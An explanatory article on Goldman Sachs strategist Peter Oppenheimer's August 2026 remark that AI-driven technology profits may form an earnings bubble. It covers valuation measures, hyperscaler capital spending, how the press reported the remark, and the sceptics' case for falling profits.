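# Peter Oppenheimer's warning of an AI earnings bubble

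## What an earnings bubble is and how it differs from a valuation bubble

In a valuation bubble, investors pay an extreme price for each dollar of a company's profit. In an earnings bubble, they pay an ordinary price for each dollar, but current and forecast profits are well above what can last, so the shares look fairly priced when they are not. On 3 August 2026, Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, wrote that technology shares did not appear to be in a valuation bubble but that "there may be an earnings bubble". *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the remark the same day and described Goldman's research as among the most consistently bullish on Wall Street.

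### Price, profit and the multiple

Earnings per share (EPS) means a company's profit divided by its number of shares. The price-earnings ratio (P/E, often just "the multiple") is the share price divided by EPS. Rearranged, that gives

price = EPS × P/E

This is true by definition for any profitable company, so it can't explain why a price moves. But it shows that a price can be too high because either the multiple or the profit is too high.

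A hypothetical share costs $200 and earns $10, a P/E of 20. Estrada (2026), in *Multiples for Valuation*, put the average P/E of US shares since 1871 at 16.4, so this share looks only somewhat expensive. But $4 of its earnings comes from a temporary rush of orders, and only the other $6 can last. Investors are therefore paying 33 times lasting earnings. When the rush ends and earnings drop to $6, a buyer who still pays 20 times earnings will pay $120, which is 40% less than before. The P/E is still 20, so the whole loss comes from the fall in earnings.

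In practice, the share could well fall further, because investors who have just seen profits drop by 40% may not still pay 20 times earnings. At 15 times, the share would fall 55% to $90. Analysts call a fall in the multiple a de-rating, and it compounds the fall in profit.

This case meets only half of Oppenheimer's own earlier definition of a bubble. Axios' *Goldman Sachs says we're not in an AI bubble (yet)* (2025) quotes him as saying that a bubble develops when share prices and valuations surge together until the companies' total value exceeds the cash flows they are likely to generate. The company behind the $200 share will never earn enough to justify that price, but the share's valuation multiple never surged.

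Others drew the distinction before Oppenheimer. In March 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, said the bubble "actually may be in the earnings themselves", which he called quite rare (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). In May BCA Research, an investment research firm, described the AI bubble as "primarily an earnings bubble rather than a valuation bubble". Its strategist Peter Berezin, whom Lichtenberg cites, gave banks before 2008 and work-from-home shares during the pandemic as earlier cases. In both, companies made a lot of money under conditions that then ended.

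### Why shares can look cheapest when profits peak

Investors have long had to deal with companies whose earnings repeatedly rise and fall by large amounts. McKinsey's *How to value cyclical companies* calls these companies cyclical and gives steel, mining, paper and chemicals as examples. Product prices in these industries swing with supply and demand, and the companies often worsen the swings by building too much capacity.

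Molodovsky (1995), in *A Theory of Price–Earnings Ratios*, the reprint of a paper from 1953, set out what this does to the multiple. Nicholas Molodovsky argued that a share's value rests on the company's earning power, meaning roughly the profit it can sustain across good years and bad. If the price follows earning power, the P/E has to move in the opposite direction to current profit:

fair P/E = normal P/E × (earning power ÷ current EPS)

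If the normal multiple is 20, the company above, which can sustain earnings of $6 a share, has a fair price of $120 every year. At that price, its P/E is 12 in a boom year when it earns $10 a share and 40 in a slump when it earns $3. The share therefore looks cheapest just before profits fall and most expensive just before they recover, although its price has not changed. Finance teachers, including the training company Corporate Finance Institute, call this the Molodovsky effect.

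In Estrada's data, the P/E of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, was 135 and 139 in the second and third quarters of 2009, because the financial crisis had wiped out most of the index's profits. Share prices had hit their low in March, so an investor who avoided stocks because of those multiples would have missed one of the better moments in decades to buy.

Molodovsky's arithmetic assumes that investors recognise a boom as a boom. An earnings bubble needs them to miss it, at least partly, and go on paying a normal multiple for abnormal profit. The invented company, with its lasting profit of $6, can be in any of these positions:

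| Case | Reported EPS | EPS that can last | Share price | P/E on reported EPS | P/E on lasting EPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom year, fairly priced | $10 | $6 | $120 | 12 | 20 |
| Earnings bubble | $10 | $6 | $200 | 20 | 33 |
| Valuation bubble | $6 | $6 | $200 | 33 | 33 |

The shares in the two bubbles are equally overpriced. Only in the valuation bubble does the ordinary P/E give it away.

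In *What Determines Price-Earnings Ratios?*, Beaver and Morse (1978) sorted US shares into groups by P/E and found that high multiples went with weak profit growth in the same year and strong growth in the year after. Investors were evidently treating some of the swing in profits as temporary, as Molodovsky's account requires. But Beaver and Morse concluded that investors foresaw only short-lived distortions, which offers little reassurance about a boom that lasts several years.

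McKinsey valued a set of companies with four-year profit cycles twice, first assuming perfect knowledge of the coming cycle and then assuming that current profits marked a new trend. Actual share prices lay close to the midpoint of the two valuations. For the invented company in its boom year, the midpoint between $120 and $200 is $160, or 16 times reported profit. That multiple is below normal, yet the share would still lose a quarter of its price if profit went back to $6. So a falling P/E during a profit boom does not rule out an earnings bubble (it may just mean a smaller one). McKinsey doesn't regard the midpoint as a mistake, because a company sometimes does break out of its old cycle and investors can't know in advance whether it will.

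### What forward P/E and CAPE can correct

Most of the argument about AI shares uses the forward P/E, the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. That expected profit is usually the consensus, the average of analysts' published forecasts. The forward P/E would solve the problem of peak profits if analysts forecast the downturns, but they tend not to.

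Analysts mostly don't forecast the fall in profits after a peak. McKinsey compared forecasts with results for 36 US cyclical companies between 1985 and 1997. For those with four-year cycles, the consensus forecast was for profits to rise, whether they were at the top of the cycle or the bottom. McKinsey suggests that incentives play a part, since a gloomy forecast can damage relations between the analyst's employer and the company, and the analyst can lose access to its managers. The sample is small and old, and the companies with four-year cycles made metals and transport equipment, which are very different from AI chips. Still, if analysts extrapolate at a peak, the forward P/E is more misleading than the P/E on current earnings. If they expect the $10 company to earn $12 next year, a $200 share has a forward P/E of under 17, and looks cheaper than it does at 20 times current earnings.

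Berezin similarly says that analysts "typically only cut profit estimates after stocks have already fallen". Lichtenberg gives the example of IBM, whose shares fell 25% on 14 July 2026. Two banks trimmed their forecasts for the company afterwards. This is weak support, because IBM had just missed its revenue target and both investors and the banks were reacting to that news.

An older remedy is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, also called the Shiller P/E after the economist Robert Shiller. It divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years, so one boom or slump has little effect on it. If the invented company earned $6 in each of nine years and $10 in the tenth, with no inflation, its ten-year average is $6.40 and its CAPE is about 31. Its ordinary P/E is only 20 because its latest profit is far above what it earned in the past.

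A gap between current profits and the ten-year average used in CAPE doesn't show why profits have risen. If a company has permanently become more profitable, CAPE makes its shares look more expensive than they are. A long boom has the opposite effect, because the high profits raise the average and lower CAPE. After six years of profits at $6 and four at $10, CAPE is down to 26 even though the lasting profit hasn't changed. Estrada puts the long-run average CAPE for US shares as a whole at 17.6, against about 41 in June 2026, so what counts as a normal valuation in 2026 depends heavily on which profits the price is divided by.

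### The contrast with 1999 and 2000

AI is usually compared to the dot-com boom, in which investors bid up internet, software and telecoms shares until the crash of 2000. On the plainest reading, that was a valuation bubble. *Goldman: The real AI risk is an earnings bubble* (Investing.com, 2026) reported that Oppenheimer's team contrasted the two periods in its August note. Dot-com valuations went much higher and came down because share prices collapsed, whereas in 2026 prices had adjusted more modestly while profits stayed exceptionally strong. The premium on software shares was close to 200% around 2000, which meant investors were paying nearly three times the ordinary multiple, compared with about 20% by August 2026.

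In 2000, anyone could see the excess by comparing share prices with company accounts, though many people found reasons to excuse it. Identifying an earnings bubble requires a forecast, which for AI is mostly about how long a few very large companies will keep spending on data centres and whether their customers will pay enough to justify that spending.

### How AI spending turns into profit

The money starts with the people and businesses that use AI, who pay the model developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. About 80% of that came from business customers who pay by usage, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

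Developers then pay for computing power, much of it from the hyperscalers. These are the largest cloud computing companies, usually Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports Anthropic's bill for the same six months. The company has also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of that sum however little its models are used, while many of its customers can cut back or leave at short notice.

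The hyperscalers' spending on chips, buildings and power equipment is capital expenditure, or capex. Estimates that Fortune (2026) reported in June had it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $739 billion in 2026. A large share goes to the chip designer NVIDIA, which on 17 November 2026 reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other cloud companies, industry and other businesses. Hyperscalers therefore supplied just over half of NVIDIA's total revenue. NVIDIA had supply commitments of $390 billion, up from $279 billion, and orders like these spread the boom to the companies that make its parts.

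When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chipmaker counts the sale as revenue straight away, but the hyperscaler spreads the cost over the equipment's assumed useful life through a yearly charge called depreciation. Rising capex therefore lifts the two companies' combined profit before most of the cost has been deducted. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, falls by the whole cost as the hyperscaler pays it. The hyperscalers could therefore report strong profits while, as Oppenheimer's team noted, their capex reduced the free cash flow that had once been a selling point of the sector.

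The chain also leaves equipment suppliers more exposed than hyperscalers. If a hyperscaler stops expanding, it can still rent out the data centres it owns, but its suppliers lose the orders for new equipment.

### Oppenheimer and the purpose of a strategist's note

Oppenheimer has followed markets since well before the dot-com boom. He started as an economist at the broker Greenwells in 1985, worked at Hambros Bank, James Capel and HSBC, joined Goldman in 2002 and became a partner in 2006, according to *Peter C Oppenheimer*, a profile from the British economic research institute NIESR. He also heads Goldman's macro research in Europe. An equity strategist at a bank studies whole markets and sectors rather than single companies, and writes notes to help clients decide which to hold more or less of.

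Those clients also buy securities through the bank, which is a reason for some caution. Sherwood News, writing about an earlier Goldman note, remarked that analysts at such banks who predict bubbles tend not to keep their jobs for long, because people who fear a crash don't buy. On that view, a bubble warning from Goldman deserves more weight than the same warning from a professional pessimist. But Oppenheimer's "may be" commits him to very little, and a client could have acted on the note by diversifying, without selling all their technology shares.

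Oppenheimer had already raised this worry the previous October, in Goldman Sachs' *Why Global Stocks Are Not Yet in a Bubble* (2025). He attributed the growth of technology shares to fundamentals rather than irrational speculation, and said the biggest risk was "that earnings disappoint".

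## What Oppenheimer wrote in August 2026 and how he reached it

Oppenheimer's remark about an earnings bubble was half of one sentence in the 3 August 2026 issue of *Global Strategy Views*, a series his team writes for clients. The note was mainly about share returns starting to come from more places. For about fifteen years the US market, the technology sector and fast-growing companies had beaten almost everything else. That began to change in 2025, and during 2026 the US was "the weakest of the major regions", according to Investing.com's *Goldman* article.

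Technology companies had the strongest profit growth of any sector in 2026, but their valuations fell the most relative to earnings. Energy shares did better despite weaker profit growth. Investors were evidently reluctant to pay for technology companies' reported growth, which Oppenheimer attributed to doubts that it would last.

### Technology shares had become cheaper against profits

The five largest US companies had traded at a higher forward P/E than the other 495 in the S&P 500 since 2017, but by August 2026 that premium had "almost disappeared". Investors normally pay a higher multiple for companies they expect to grow faster, so they were now paying almost nothing extra for the top five's expected growth.

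A premium can also disappear because other shares become more expensive, as some had. Industrial companies had the highest multiples of any sector worldwide, above their range of the past 20 years, while technology's multiples had fallen back to their historical average. Oppenheimer's team attributed part of this to a capex "super cycle", in which spending by technology companies lifts the growth prospects of older industries.

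Software shares de-rated further, which cut their premium over the global market to the roughly 20% mentioned earlier. Meanwhile, hardware replaced software as the technology sector's leader, as demand for computing capacity raised profits at memory and chip companies. Times of Oman's *Goldman Sachs sees no valuation bubble in technology* (2026) reported that these shares de-rated too, because hardware and chips are cyclical and investors doubted that the profits would last. This follows from Molodovsky's arithmetic when investors at least partly recognise a boom. The shift to hardware also made the sector's profits less dependable, because software customers mostly renew their subscriptions each year, whereas a customer who has finished building a data centre can stop ordering memory.

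The pattern was similar in the broader market. The ordinary S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so a few giants dominate the result, while the equal-weighted version counts each company the same. Oppenheimer's team noted that the equal-weighted index had beaten the ordinary one by more than 7.3%, which had not happened since 2009. According to Lichtenberg, the reasons they gave included resilient economies, more mergers and acquisitions, and a sharp reversal in recent weeks among the shares that had been rising fastest. The team was fairly cheerful about the stock market as a whole, and called the change "a healthy normalization" after years in which a handful of companies had dominated.

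### The same shares had become more expensive against cash

For about a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, the big technology companies could meet fast-growing demand for software and cloud computing without spending much of their cash on buildings and machines. Oppenheimer's team described an "explosion in capex" among the hyperscalers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. That spending reduced their free cash flow and pushed them to raise money by borrowing and selling shares.

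Strategists track this with the free-cash-flow yield, a company's free cash flow divided by its market value. Suppose a company is worth $2,000, takes in $100 a year from its operations and spends $30 on capex. Its free cash flow is $70 and its yield is 3.5%. If it raises capex to $80, free cash flow drops to $20 and the yield to 1%. But if the extra equipment lasts five years, depreciation lowers first-year profit by only about $10, so the P/E hardly changes. Oppenheimer's team found that the yield on the US market, where hyperscalers have a large weight, had fallen sharply relative to markets such as Europe's.

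In the last week of July, Microsoft's shares rose 18% and Amazon's 10% after both reported results, while Meta's fell nearly 10% and Alphabet's fell by as much as 4%. Nearly all of them had reported strong profits. Lichtenberg thinks investors had stopped rewarding capex for its own sake and were asking where the money would come from. One week of share prices can't establish that, but it fits the longer de-rating Oppenheimer described.

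He also thought that government debt, heavy bond issuance and persistent inflation had raised the cost of capital, "leaving earnings as the key driver of returns". When investors can get more from bonds, they have less reason to pay a rising multiple of earnings for shares, so share prices can only rise about as fast as profits. On this view, investors' returns depend heavily on whether the profits last.

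### How the dividend discount model works

Oppenheimer used both P/Es and implied growth to rule out a valuation bubble. Implied growth is the long-run growth rate that would justify today's share price under a given valuation model. He estimated it with a one-stage dividend discount model, which treats a share as worth the cash it will pay its owner in future.

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could put today's dollar to work in the meantime. So the model discounts each future payout by the return that investors require. Call that return r, next year's payout D, and the yearly growth of payouts g. The price is then

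price = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r, the terms shrink and the endless sum comes to

price = next payout ÷ (required return − growth)

"One-stage" means that a single growth rate applies forever. (More elaborate versions start with a few years of fast growth and then slow down.) Dividing the payout by the price gives the payout yield, so the formula rearranges to

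implied growth = required return − payout yield

For example, if a share costs $250 and the company expects to earn $10 a share next year, its forward P/E is 25. If the company pays out half of that profit, or $5 a share, the payout yield is 2%. If investors require a return of 8% a year, the price implies that payouts will grow by 6% a year forever. Few companies could manage that, since they would eventually outgrow the economy. The implied growth rate is therefore more useful for comparing periods than as a forecast.

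Nobody can observe the required return directly, so the analyst has to assume one. Oppenheimer, Bell and Jaisson (2023), in *Why AI is not a Bubble*, set out a version of the model that they called "crude". They assumed that investors always want 4 percentage points more from shares than from government bonds, a gap known as the equity risk premium. Their formula for growth after inflation was

implied real growth = 4% + real bond yield − dividend yield

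where the real bond yield is the ten-year US government bond yield minus the inflation that bond investors expect. They applied it to the S&P 500, but the paper also has the figures needed to try it on US technology shares. In 2023 these had a dividend yield of about 1% and the real bond yield was close to 2%, so the formula gives growth of 5% a year above inflation. In 2000 technology shares paid virtually no dividends and the real bond yield was around 4%, which gives about 8%.

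In August 2026 Oppenheimer's team likewise found that implied growth for the technology sector had risen since 2020 but was still well below its dot-com peak.

Implied growth was rising while P/Es were falling, which can happen if the required return goes up or companies pay out less of their profit. If the P/E of the same $250 share drops from 25 to 20, the required return rises from 8% to 9%, and the company cuts its payout from 50% of profit to 40% to pay for data centres, the payout yield is still 2%. Implied growth therefore rises from 6% to 7%, even though the share is a fifth cheaper relative to its profit.

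A rise in implied growth therefore has two possible explanations. Oppenheimer and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that investors must be assuming much faster growth to offset higher interest rates. But investors may instead have accepted a smaller reward for holding shares than the analyst assumes, in which case the model overstates the growth they expect. The lower payout is easier to interpret. A company that keeps cash back for data centres needs them to produce growth, so a share price that holds up while payouts shrink depends more on the spending paying off.

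### Why the model can't find an earnings bubble

The payout in the formula comes out of current or forecast profit. If that profit is too high to last, the payout yield is also too high, and implied growth is too low.

Suppose the $10 of profit behind the $250 share is 30% above its sustainable level. Sustainable profit is then about $7.70 and the sustainable payout about $3.85. The true payout yield is 1.5%, so the growth needed to justify the price is about 6.5%, although the model still gives 6%. If 6% is the right growth rate, that half-point gap means the share is worth only $192, or 23% less than its price.

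Larger excesses do surprisingly little to the growth figure. The table below keeps the required return at 8%, the reported P/E at 25 and the payout at half of profit:

| Profit above what can last | P/E on lasting profit | Growth the model reports | Growth the price really needs | Fall in price if growth is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 30% | 32.5 | 6.0% | 6.5% | 23% |
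| 60% | 40 | 6.0% | 6.8% | 38% |
| 100% | 50 | 6.0% | 7.0% | 50% |

The last row is close to dot-com pricing. In the 2023 paper, the largest technology companies of March 2000 have an average P/E of 52, which on these assumptions also requires growth of about 7%. So if profits were twice their sustainable level, shares at 25 times profit would be about as overpriced as the leaders of 2000, but the model would still show implied growth well below the dot-com level. The model can support the first half of Oppenheimer's sentence, that there is no valuation bubble, but it can't help assess the second half.

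For the second half, Oppenheimer used the technology sector's average annual profit growth over the past ten years, which he said had "accelerated well beyond the 2000 peaks". A temporary boom does affect this measure. If profits grow by 10% a year for ten years, but a rush of orders lifts the final year's profit 30% above that trend, the average rises from 10% to 12.9%, whereas the same excess moves implied growth by only half a percentage point.

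But ten-year growth would look the same whether AI had made these companies permanently more profitable or had brought them a few years of exceptional orders.

Lichtenberg argues that Oppenheimer's numbers make the technology sector's profits harder to trust, since actual growth has passed the extremes of the dot-com years while expected growth hasn't. An earnings bubble would produce this gap, but so would sensibly cautious investors who saw ten years of extraordinary growth and didn't assume ten more. In 2000, investors did assume that growth would continue, and share prices depended on growth that never came. On these figures, "may be" seems about right. The figures are a good reason to examine the profits, but they give little indication of what an examination would find.

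### From "not a bubble" to "may be"

By August 2026, Oppenheimer had been addressing whether there was a bubble for at least eight years. Until that year, his main reason for saying there wasn't one was that profits were high.

In June 2018 Oppenheimer and Guillaume Jaisson published "Why Technology is not a bubble". The five largest US companies were all technology companies for the first time, which alarmed some investors. FA Magazine's *Goldman Sachs doesn't think there's a bubble in tech stocks* reported that the five traded at 22.6 times earnings, less than half the multiple of the five leaders during the internet bubble. The two strategists attributed most of the companies' success to revenues and earnings "rather than speculation about the future". Oppenheimer made the same case that summer on the Goldman Sachs podcast *Why Technology is Not a Bubble* (2018), stressing the companies'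 extraordinary "earnings power".

The 2023 paper extended the argument to AI, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The seven largest technology companies traded at 25 times the profit that analysts forecast for two years ahead, compared with 52 times for the leaders of 2000. They were also more profitable and held more cash relative to their market value. Their return on equity, which is profit divided by shareholders' capital, was 44%, compared with 28% for the leaders of 2000, and they kept 25% of revenue as profit, compared with 16%.

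Oppenheimer and colleagues also described how the stock market usually responds to a new technology. Shares first rise for good reasons. Exuberance then drives valuations to levels that the industry as a whole can't justify, the bubble bursts, and a few surviving companies bring the technology into the wider economy. They placed AI in the first phase. This pattern doesn't obviously fit August 2026, when profits were growing and valuation multiples were shrinking.

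Their example of Britain's first canals comes closer. The canals earned excellent returns in the late eighteenth century, and the profits attracted so much new capital that the return on canals fell from 50% before the bubble to 5% by the 1800s. A quarter of a century later, only one canal in four could still pay a dividend. There was also a valuation bubble in the early 1790s, but an investor who looked only at the early profits would have been badly misled.

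In March 2025, Oppenheimer, Bell and colleagues (2025) still held in *25 Years on; Lessons from the bursting of the technology bubble* that technology was not in a bubble, because "strong profit fundamentals" justified the rise in prices. But they now gave more weight to overspending on capex, naming it as one of the main risks, along with new competition and the market's dependence on a few companies.

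Their cautionary example was the telecoms industry of the late 1990s. Investors saw telecoms companies as a relatively safe way to buy into the internet, since they had large customer bases, stable profits and networks that everyone would need. The companies then expanded the US fibre-optic network from one million miles of cable in 1996 to ten million by 2000, much of it with borrowed money. New competitors did the same, and the returns on this capital fell far short of what investors had expected. The hyperscalers resemble those companies more than dot-com start-ups, though in early 2025 the hyperscalers were far more profitable and carried much less debt.

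In October 2025, Oppenheimer called disappointing profits the biggest risk to the market. He thought valuations were stretched but "not yet" at the levels of past bubbles, and Axios quotes him as saying that a disappointment could cause "a significant correction". He saw some early signs of excess. Newly listed US companies were gaining 30% on average on their first day of trading, the most since the late 1990s. But he noted that the big companies were still funding most of their investment from their own cash flow. Goldman Sachs told investors to watch for a shift towards debt.

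The multiples then fell. Fortune's *The AI trade is over* (2026) reported in April that, according to Oppenheimer, technology had just had one of its worst spells relative to the world market since the early 1970s. The sector's forward P/E was below that of consumer staples companies, which sell goods such as food and soap. 赵 (Zhao) reports in *高盛再谈AI热潮现状* that another Goldman note, in June, already treated an earnings bubble as the main danger.

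Oppenheimer never reversed his view of valuations. He thought they were tolerable in 2018 and 2023, stretched in October 2025 and back to normal by August 2026. But by then he had doubts about strong profits, which he had cited in his earlier papers as evidence that share prices were reasonable. Cash flow had changed just as much, since the companies he had praised for their cash in 2023 were now raising money from outside investors.

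His earlier judgments have held up well so far. Technology profits kept growing after 2018 and after 2023, and anyone who sold on fears of a bubble in either year missed large gains. But each time he compared share prices with current or forecast profits and assumed those profits were sound, which was safer to assume about software subscriptions in 2018 than about memory chips in 2026.

His advice barely changed either. In Goldman Sachs' *AI stocks aren't in a bubble*, published during the early enthusiasm for generative AI, he recommended that investors diversify into smaller technology companies and the "old economy", which would benefit from infrastructure spending. In October 2025 Goldman again suggested diversifying across regions and sectors, including physical infrastructure and capital goods. The August note supported the same approach by emphasizing that a wider range of markets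 and sectors was now doing well.

This advice protects investors better against a valuation bubble than against an earnings bubble. If technology shares are just too expensive, an investor can move into cheaper industrial shares. But if AI capex has inflated technology profits, it has also inflated those of many industrial companies, which supply the generators, cooling equipment and construction. Industrials were also the most expensive sector in the world by August 2026. Moving into European shares or businesses with little connection to data centres would spread the risk better.

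### How the press reported the note

Lichtenberg's Fortune article appeared on the day of the note, under a headline saying that Wall Street bulls "are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real". Oppenheimer had written only that there "may be" such a bubble. Lichtenberg quotes him accurately in the text but introduces the quotation with "conceding".

The plural "bulls" is also an overstatement, because Oppenheimer was the article's only new voice on mispriced profits. Lichtenberg pairs him with Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, but Slok's note of the same day was about portfolios that combine shares and bonds. The others in the article who speak of mispriced profits, Peter Berezin and the economist Steve Hanke, had done so before August.

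The wording became even more definite as the story spread. The headline of *华尔街承认科技盈利泡沫 60/40组合或首当其冲* (2026), published the next day on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, says that Wall Street "admits" a technology earnings bubble, without the "starting to". The article's text still says that profit growth "may" have formed one. Investing.com's headline called an earnings bubble "the real AI risk", which is closer to what Oppenheimer meant, since a risk might not happen. Times of Oman's headline kept the doubt by calling the bubble "possible".

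Times of Oman also printed the note's next sentence, which Lichtenberg and Investing.com left out: "Investors have reflected these concerns and there is Value that is emerging." Oppenheimer was telling clients that prices already reflected at least some of the doubts about profits, and that some technology shares might be worth buying. Goldman's November outlook was consistent with that. Webindia123's *Global equities seen extending rally in 2027 despite sharp slowdown in earnings* (2026) reported that the bank expected shares to keep rising even as profit growth slowed sharply.

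Shares can offer emerging value despite a possible earnings bubble, but only if their price-to-earnings multiples have fallen enough to offset the inflated profits. If profit is 30% above its sustainable level, the multiple has to fall by 23%, for example from 25 to about 19. A buyer paying 19 times reported profit is then paying about 25 times sustainable profit, the same multiple as before the boom. If the multiple has fallen by less, the share has become more expensive relative to sustainable profit, even though its reported multiple is lower.

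## The case that AI profits are a bubble and will fall

Two months before Oppenheimer's note warned that AI earnings may be a bubble, Peter Berezin had made much the same claim with more certainty. His report for BCA Research at the end of May, *Earnings Bubbles Are Still Bubbles*, argued that the AI bubble would burst, as all bubbles do. But BCA Research added that its indicators of AI demand did not suggest this was imminent.

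### Who said it before August 2026

In late 2025, Berezin thought investors might soon begin to punish AI companies for raising capex, according to Sharecafe's *BCA Research Warns of Emerging AI Bubble*. By May he was more concerned about the profits that this capex creates for suppliers. BlockBeats' *BCA Chief Discusses AI Bubble Peak* (2026) reports that he singled out chip companies and compared them with property developers before 2008, whose P/Es also looked low until their profits disappeared. TechNews' *與網路泡沫不同，專家：當前問題是獲利泡沫* (2026) reported his argument to readers in Taiwan on 8 June, a day when US and Asian shares fell heavily.

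John Higgins of Capital Economics had made a similar argument earlier, in March, but more tentatively. He thought AI profits could fall if demand for AI turned out lower than the hyperscalers had planned for, or if a weak economy dragged profits down even though demand for AI held up. At the time he saw "no sign of such a retreat", according to *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?* in Barron's. In May Capital Economics still did not expect a bust. By July the firm was warning that forecasts for profits and capital spending might soon become difficult to sustain, the Brazilian business site NeoFeed reported.

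Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*, reported figures that Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, gave on 3 June. Since 1985 analysts have on average predicted profit growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, and the companies have delivered about 7%. The long-term forecast had now reached 20.2% a year, above the 18.6% of 2000. If profits grew at 7% a year instead, after five years they would be 44% below forecast, at 1.4 times their starting level rather than 2.5 times.

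That would badly disappoint shareholders, but profits would still have risen by 40%. Lamont's figures are therefore evidence that forecasts are too high, which is easier to show than that current profits are too high. A warning from Ben Inker of the investment firm GMO, which NeoFeed quotes from the *Financial Times*, is also about forecasts. He said they were rising at a rate never seen outside a recovery from a crisis.

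### How the profits would fall

Sceptics who expect AI profits to fall start with how fast capex has been growing. On the estimates given earlier, the hyperscalers' capex rose by $323 billion in 2026, to $739 billion. Capex would have to exceed $1 trillion in 2027 for suppliers' sales to grow by as much again. A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished on 20 August argues that this won't happen. It says the US doesn't have enough construction workers, generating capacity or chip factories, and that the hyperscalers are running short of cash.

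A slower rise in capex wouldn't reduce anyone's profit by itself. If capex stayed at $739 billion a year and prices held, suppliers would go on earning what they earn now. For profits to fall, suppliers would have to lower their prices or their customers would have to cut spending, and most sceptics expect both.

The argument that prices will fall rests on the shortage of chips and memory. When a product is scarce, buyers bid up its price, and nearly all of the increase is profit because the product costs no more to make. Dhaval Joshi, until recently a strategist at BCA, therefore prefers to call AI a "profit margin bubble". One of his examples, in Lichtenberg's *There isn’t just one AI bubble, strategist says* (2026), is DDR3, a nearly obsolete type of memory chip whose price rose 600% in less than a year.

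High margins attract new supply. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, announced plans to invest more than $520 billion in a chip-making hub. NeoFeed reports that Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crisis, called this the beginning of the end. But new factories take years to build, and Dave Vellante points out in SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) that shortages of memory, chip packaging and power also make it take longer to find out whether the industry has overbuilt. He writes that the bubble "pops if scarcity clears before utilization and cash flow catch up".

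Suppose a chipmaker sells 100 chips at $10 each and spends $4 making each one, for a profit of $600. New factories open and the price falls to $8. If the company still sells 100 chips, its profit drops to $400, so a 20% price cut reduces profit by a third. If customers also order 20% fewer chips, perhaps because they no longer fear running out, profit falls to $320, 47% below the original $600.

At the lower price, the company would have to sell 150 chips to earn its old profit. Optimists expect sales to rise by something like this much, since cheaper computing makes more uses of AI worth paying for. So the sceptics' argument depends on how much demand rises when prices fall, which they mostly don't estimate.

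Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, gives the fullest case that hyperscalers will cut their spending. He argues in *Data-center reality check could slam brakes on AI earnings boom* (Klement, 2026) that users switch easily between AI models, as they could when Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in March. A hyperscaler tied to one developer loses business when that developer falls behind. If it competes to host whichever developer is ahead, it has to accept lower margins. Klement thinks this could eventually push hyperscalers into losses unless they cut capex, and that such cuts would reduce chipmakers' orders.

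Klement puts the profits of S&P 500 companies at almost 60% above their long-run trend, compared with a previous post-war record of 44%. A return to trend would cut current profits by more than a third. If analysts are right about the next two years, profits will be twice their trend level by mid-2028, and a return to trend would then halve them. In BCA Research's *Bull/Bear Debate* (2026), the bears, Berezin and Arthur Budaghyan, expected a "30-40% correction" when the bubble burst. Klement's current figure implies roughly the same fall in share prices if price-earnings multiples do not change.

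Like CAPE, the trend line can't show whether profits have moved to a permanently higher level. Klement himself says the fall "is not inevitable", because AI could bring in enough new revenue to justify the spending.

### Why the damage could reach the wider economy

Berezin's colleague Rajeeb Pramanik argues in *The Earnings Bubble Risk* that an earnings bubble is more dangerous for the economy than a valuation bubble. When investors only bid up the price of existing shares, a crash destroys paper wealth. But AI profits come from real spending on buildings and machines. If that spending falls, construction work and factory orders fall too, unused capacity discourages new investment, and shareholders become poorer and spend less.

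Debt could worsen the harm if AI profits fall. An earlier Bloomberg column, published on Advisor Perspectives (2026) on 31 July, compares data centres with the houses that backed mortgages before 2008. Analysts expected hyperscalers to borrow more than $200 billion in 2026, up from $125 billion in 2025. A strategist at the bank Société Générale used the price of insurance against default to calculate that the average hyperscaler was about 80% more likely to default than a typical investment-grade company. Five years earlier, it had been two-thirds less likely. Oracle raises that average considerably. The column also says it would be hyperbole to predict a full repeat of 2008.

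Past bubbles don't divide cleanly into valuation bubbles and earnings bubbles. The dot-com boom had both extreme valuations and debt-funded overbuilding by telecoms companies, yet the recession that followed was one of the mildest in memory. The harm probably depends more on how much companies build and who lends them the money than on whether the excess is in valuations or profits.

### Three different claims

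People who call AI profits a bubble can mean that the profits are overstated, that they are real but temporary, or that selling AI is unprofitable.

The financial planner Kevin Webb makes the first claim in Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?*, published in November 2026. He points to weak cash flow, alleged aggressive accounting and circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers. Klement reports, citing the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that circular arrangements accounted for over half of hyperscalers' revenue in 2025 and almost all of chipmakers'. These figures may count every sale between companies with financial ties. Suppliers can't have funded nearly all of their own sales, since, as Oppenheimer noted in October 2025, the big companies still funded most of their investment from their own cash flow.

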